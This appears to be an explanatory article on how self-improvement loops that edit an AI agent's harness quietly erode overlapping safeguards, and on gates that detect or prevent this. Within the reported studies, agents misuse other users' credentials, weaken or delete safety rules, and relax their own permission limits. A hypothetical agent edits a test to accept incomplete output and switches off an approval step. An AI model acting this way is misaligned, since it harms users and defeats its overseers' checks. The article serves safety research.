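Zhang and colleagues found safety failures that occur as soon as certain updates are active together, so testing the right combination can reveal them. Other damage has no visible effect at first. For example, if two safeguards prevent the same harm, a change can remove one and the system will behave as it did before.

Suppose the shop has two protections against paying a refund twice. The refund agent's instructions require it to look up earlier payments, and the payment tool blocks a second refund for the same order. A candidate drops the look-up, which saves time. Unlike in the earlier example, the selection set includes 1,000 duplicates. Neither the incumbent nor the candidate pays any of them twice, but the candidate avoids it only because the payment tool blocks them. The gate correctly measures zero present harm. But the shop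 now depends on the payment tool alone, and if it switches to a tool that doesn't block duplicates, the agent will start paying them.

Engineers call overlapping protections "defence in depth". One known drawback is that the system doesn't react when a single barrier fails, so people who disable one by mistake see no sign that they have done so.

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studies this problem in loops that edit an agent's harness. It calls the deletion of a safeguard "masked" if the remaining safeguards still block the harm, and calls the gradual loss of safeguards through such deletions "masked erosion."

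### Margin

Let T be the set of safeguards in a harness, and let h(T) be the share of risky tasks on which an agent with those safeguards does harm. A risky task is one that contains a trap, such as a duplicate refund request. So and colleagues call T protected if h(T) is at most 0.05. The margin of T is the fewest deletions that lead to an unprotected set:

m(T) = min |T \ T′|, taken over all subsets T′ of T with h(T′) > 0.05.

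Here |T \ T′| is the number of safeguards in T but not in T′. The shop's refund system has a margin of 2 with both protections and 1 without the look-up, although h is zero in both cases.

A deletion from a protected harness is masked if the harness stays protected and exposing if it does not. After a masked deletion, the agent does harm on at most 5% of risky tasks, so a gate that checks four of them has at most a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of detecting any new harm. Checking more tasks gives a better estimate of h(T), but the margin depends on what happens when further safeguards are missing, and an ordinary gate never runs the harness without them.

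### Measuring every combination

So and colleagues used two simulated environments with four written safeguards each, and measured the harm for all 16 subsets. In AppWorld, an agent works with apps on behalf of a user, and its notes contain login details. In the risky tasks, the note for the app it needs holds another user's working credentials. A fixed program, not a language model, counts it as harm if the agent uses the other person's account for anything beyond logging in. The safeguards are:

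- a label on each note that names its owner
- a rule to use noted credentials only if they match the user's own
- a rule to check after logging in that the account is the right one
- a general rule never to act for anyone else

In the other environment, OpsSim, the agent clears outdated entries from a computer system. In risky tasks, the notes suggest a command that would also delete an entry still in use. The safeguards include asking the owner before any deletion.

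The table shows some of the AppWorld results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model in the study.

| Safeguards in the harness | Harm rate on risky tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 2 |
| All except the owner labels | 0.008 | 1 |
| Owner labels only | 0 | 1 |
| Credential rule only | 0.008 | 1 |
| Account check and general rule | 0.058 | 0 |
| General rule only | 0.167 | 0 |
| Account check only | 0.417 | 0 |
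| None | 0.692 | 0 |

The full harness has a margin of 2 because removing the owner labels and the credential rule leaves a harm rate of 0.058, just above the limit. With a limit of 0.10, its margin would be 3. The first four rows have almost the same harm rate, so a gate that measured only harm could hardly distinguish the full harness from one with a single safeguard.

So and colleagues classified the deletions using one set of tasks and measured new harm on another. They counted harm as new if the candidate did harm on a task where the incumbent did not. Deletions that left the harness protected caused new harm on 1.6% of risky tasks, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left it unprotected. At the 1.6% rate, a check of four risky tasks would detect new harm about 6% of the time.

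They then ran 411 loops under ten acceptance rules. In 393 of them, each round proposed deleting one of the remaining safeguards, chosen at random. These loops show how the acceptance rules respond to deletions, not how often a real generator would propose them. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely. Most loops had eight rounds and compared the harness before and after the proposed change on 40 tasks, about four of them risky.

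### Drift

In tests with DeepSeek on AppWorld, deleting a safeguard had little effect on the agent's success at ordinary tasks. The greedy rule still accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, because the agent's results vary between runs and the version without the safeguard often scored higher by luck. The rule also accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing. This acceptance by chance is what So and colleagues call drift, a term borrowed from population genetics.

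Five of the six greedy loops ended unprotected, and four of those had no safeguards left. Gates that checked only task success accepted 32 masked deletions. The selection batches included 114 risky tasks, and the candidate caused no new harm on any of them. The apparent gains weren't real either, since the final greedy harnesses solved an average of 35.8% of fresh ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the starting harness.

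Six loops used McNemar's test, the paired significance test that Hu and Tang used, and none ended unprotected. The test accepted only 4% of deletions, which slows drift but doesn't stop it. In projections by So and colleagues, such a loop has a 19% chance of being unprotected after 64 rounds and a 77% chance after 200. The test also blocks most small improvements. When given an edit that really raised task success by 7.5 points, it accepted the edit in 8% of trials, while the greedy rule accepted it in 96%.

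### Selection, and why a larger batch can be worse

A significance test gives much less protection when a safeguard gets in the way of the work. In one version of OpsSim, the agent had only three steps per task, and asking the owner or doing a trial run used one of them. DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Under the paired test, 7 of 12 loops lost protection, compared with 11 of 12 under the greedy rule. The deletion truly raises the score, so the gate favours it, which So and colleagues call selection.

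An approximate formula covers both drift and selection. Let g be the average gain in success per task from a deletion, σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a single task, and n the number of tasks in the batch. Then

z = g√n / σ,

and the chance of acceptance is about Φ(z) under the greedy rule and Φ(z − 1.645) under a paired test at the 5% level. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If g is zero, the greedy rule accepts about half of all deletions, or fewer once ties count as failures, and the paired test accepts 5%. If g is positive, z grows with the square root of n, so both chances approach 1 as the batch gets larger.

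So and colleagues tested this in a four-step version of OpsSim, where the safeguards did not hurt DeepSeek's performance. They then made one safeguard hurt performance by having the simulated owner fail to answer on a fixed share of tasks. The agent could complete those tasks only if its harness did not tell it to ask the owner.

| Tasks per batch | Success lost because of the safeguard | Loops with the paired test that ended unprotected |
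|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 0 of 6 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0 of 6 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 1 of 6 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 6 of 6 |
| 120 | 0.03 | 5 of 6 |
| 120 | 0.08 | 5 of 6 |

When the safeguard's cost was 0.15, none of the six harnesses was lost with a batch of 20 tasks, and all six were lost with a batch of 40. A short calculation explains most of the difference. If the deletion turns 15% of tasks from failures into successes and breaks none, the paired test needs at least five wins. The chance of getting them is about 17% with 20 tasks and 74% with 40.

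Smaller batches are a poor remedy, though. The gate with 20 tasks accepted none of the 48 proposed deletions, but it would have rejected harmless changes with the same gain about as often. The underlying problem is that the score includes the safeguard's drawbacks but not the harm it prevents, so measuring the score more accurately makes the gate more likely to accept the safeguard's deletion.

The results for 120 tasks are less reliable than the others because the test counted repeated tasks as new evidence. For those batches, So and colleagues drew tasks, with repeats, from only 60 ordinary and 60 risky ones. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances.

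So and colleagues had predicted the pattern before they ran these loops. In their simulation, a loop had an even chance of losing protection at a cost of 0.20 with 20 tasks, 0.09 with 40 and 0.03 with 120. Of the 177 predictions they registered in advance, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part, and they could not score the other 6. Seven of the 14 tests behind the main claims came out as predicted. None of the other seven reversed a claim, but in two of them a gate that checks for harm protected the harness less well than expected. They proposed drift as the explanation for the AppWorld results only after a selection effect they had predicted there did not recur in a new sample.

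### What harm audits leave behind

An owner could measure harm as well as success. One gate used the greedy rule but also rejected any candidate that caused new harm on a risky task in the batch. In the AppWorld loops, it detected new harm in 14 of 18 exposing deletions but in only 2 of 29 masked deletions. A stricter gate took each candidate that passed the greedy rule, ran it 120 times on risky tasks, and rejected it if it caused any new harm or if its harm rate was above 5%.

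No loop with the stricter gate ended unprotected, but five of the six final harnesses had a margin of only 1. In a version of OpsSim where each trap had exactly one safeguard, no safeguards were lost under the same audit. It rejected all 23 deletions that passed the greedy rule, because each caused harm that the audit could detect.

The lost safety margin mattered when So and colleagues ran the final AppWorld harnesses with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. In one loop, the gate that checked the batch for new harm had accepted the deletion of three safeguards in the first three rounds, leaving only the credential rule. That loop's final harness misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B.

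| Gate | Runs on risky tasks | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | None used for acceptance | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, no new harm in the batch | About 4 per batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, large audit | 120 per version | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Paired test | None used for acceptance | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

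Some harnesses in this table were already unprotected with DeepSeek. To isolate the effect of lost margin, So and colleagues also compared only the harnesses that were still protected with DeepSeek. When run with Qwen3-30B, the harnesses from the greedy rule and other gates without a significance test misused credentials in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for those from the paired test. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference was only 2.5 percentage points.

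The large effect therefore depends on a switch to a much weaker model. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few owners would choose it for this work. It misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs when the harness kept the owner labels and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 runs with the labels alone, and in 89 of 200 runs without the labels. This pattern suggests that it wasn't simply trying credentials at random when it got stuck. DeepSeek could rely on either the labels or the credential rule, while Qwen3-30B needed the labels.

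Margin is also limited as a measure because it counts how many safeguards can fail under one model, but doesn't identify which of them another model would need. Two harnesses had a margin of 1 with DeepSeek. With Qwen3-30B, the harness with owner labels and the general rule caused no misuse in 40 runs, while the one with only the credential rule caused misuse in 23 of 40.

A model's own habits can also act as a safeguard. In a simulated shop from another benchmark, So and colleagues deleted the rule that the agent must ask for confirmation before changing a record. DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. If that rule eroded, there would be no consequences until someone used a model without the habit, and there might never be any.

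*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that optimised programs can pass a complete set of initial tests and become unsafe when authorisation starts to depend on something new. An agent's own checks may not give a warning. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs with their own runtime checks in five kinds of task. In four of the five kinds, the checks missed at least half of the failures that resulted when the environment changed. The agents could usually repair a failure once something else had detected it.

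### Rules intact, behaviour changed

Running the optimiser GEPA is a more realistic test than planting deletions, because GEPA generates its own edits. In three runs on AppWorld, So and colleagues used GEPA unmodified and scored only task success. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word and caused no harm with DeepSeek.

However, two of the harnesses had a new notes template that told the agent to log in with the stored credentials, in one case with the words "use these exact credentials". With Qwen3-30B, the agent misused credentials in 2 and 5 of 40 runs under these two harnesses, compared with none of 80 under the starting harness. No safeguard had disappeared, so counting the remaining rules would not have revealed the problem. The new instruction conflicted with the rules, and only DeepSeek followed the rules reliably. Three runs with seven cases of misuse on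 a handful of tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens.

The loops in which DeepSeek rewrote the harness freely support the same conclusion. When So and colleagues asked it to make the harness cheaper to run, it rarely deleted a safeguard and more often weakened its wording. One proposal kept the account check but told the agent to perform it only when a note's owner was uncertain, so the agent would check only when it already suspected a problem. When this version was the only safeguard in the harness, misuse occurred in 63% of risky runs, compared with 38% for the original. Gates in these loops accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. On fresh tasks, the ten edits raised success by an average of 7.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 16.3), so relaxing the checks probably did improve success to some extent.

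### Keeping safety text out of the loop

The simplest remedy is to stop the loop from editing its safeguards. Before the gate scored each candidate, So and colleagues reset the safety text to its original wording. In four loops that allowed free rewriting, the final harnesses solved 72.5% of fresh ordinary tasks, more than with any other gate tried in these loops. The harnesses caused no harm with DeepSeek and led to misuse in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B.

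Freezing also worked in the version of OpsSim where the safeguards took up scarce steps. So and colleagues froze only the rule to ask the owner and let the loop delete the rest. All six loops stayed protected and solved about 95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 100% under the greedy rule. Keeping the loss this small depended on knowing which safeguard was sufficient by itself, which they had learned by measuring all 16 combinations.

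The owner also has to know which text affects safety. One of the four AppWorld harnesses with frozen rules gained a tip outside those rules that discouraged "extra profile/account checks". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. Freezing the written rules would not prevent any of these edits.

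Permissions therefore need a limit that the software enforces. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, studied agents that could change their own settings, including where they could write files and who could contact them. Without protection, GPT-5.6 Luna relaxed one of its limits in 25 of 72 requests. Instructions that named the protected settings stopped the model from relaxing them when a request used the same names. When a request only described a goal, the model relaxed a limit in 8 of 36 cases without those instructions and 10 of 36 with them.

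The models tried to make such a change in 65 of 167 requests, and a check built into the settings tool blocked every attempt. Hossain and Mahmud count attempts because zero harmful changes could mean either that a safeguard worked or that nothing ever challenged it. The check covers only that tool, so an agent that can run system commands could still edit the settings file directly.

### Testing with each safeguard removed

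If the loop must be free to edit its safeguards, the gate can test for margin directly. The margin-aware gate from So and colleagues first applies the greedy rule. If the candidate changes the safety text, the gate then removes each remaining safeguard in turn and runs the agent on 30 risky tasks. It accepts the candidate only if every reduced version is protected. This resembles mutation testing, but it tests the other safeguards instead of a test suite.

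In the refund example, the gate would switch off the payment tool's refusal and then test the candidate, which lacks the look-up. The agent would pay duplicate refunds, and the gate would reject the candidate. The incumbent would pass the same test because it still has the look-up, and either protection alone is enough to prevent duplicates.

None of the six AppWorld loops with this gate ended unprotected. Their final harnesses misused credentials in about 4% of runs with Qwen3-30B, compared with 21% after the large harm audit. The two gates needed a similar number of extra runs. But the removal tests were noisy, and four of the six harnesses still ended with a margin of 1. A version that does harm on 10% of risky tasks has an 18% chance of passing a test of 30 such tasks.

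The gate can also lower the agent's performance on ordinary tasks when safeguards slow the agent down. In the three-step version of OpsSim, the gate kept all six loops protected by retaining three safeguards, but the agent solved only 65% of ordinary tasks. Freezing the one sufficient rule had given the same protection, and the agent had solved 95%. The gate also doesn't prevent weaker wording. It let the credential rule become weaker in all three loops where DeepSeek could rewrite the harness freely.

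Kumar, Talreja and Jha (2026) propose a "semantic floor", which So and colleagues describe as checking that an edited safeguard still behaves like a reference version, not just that it is present. This should catch a rule whose new wording already allows harm, but a harness that has lost one of two sufficient safeguards still behaves safely. So and colleagues modelled the method as a requirement that every accepted harness stay protected. In their projection, the harness stayed protected, but its margin fell to about 1 within eight rounds. They did not run the method in actual loops.

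The result of a removal test also depends on the model that runs it. When So and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, the gate accepted no deletions, because with that model even the original harness was unsafe without its owner labels. An owner who plans to change models can run the tests with the new model before switching.

Rejecting every new candidate doesn't help if a change in conditions has already made the deployed version unsafe. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* found that loops can keep an unsafe version in use because they usually respond to a rejection by leaving the deployed version in place. In its experiments, safety improved when the loop tested the deployed version under current conditions, updated the old scores in its archive and kept a tested fallback version. Most of the useful efficiency gains remained.
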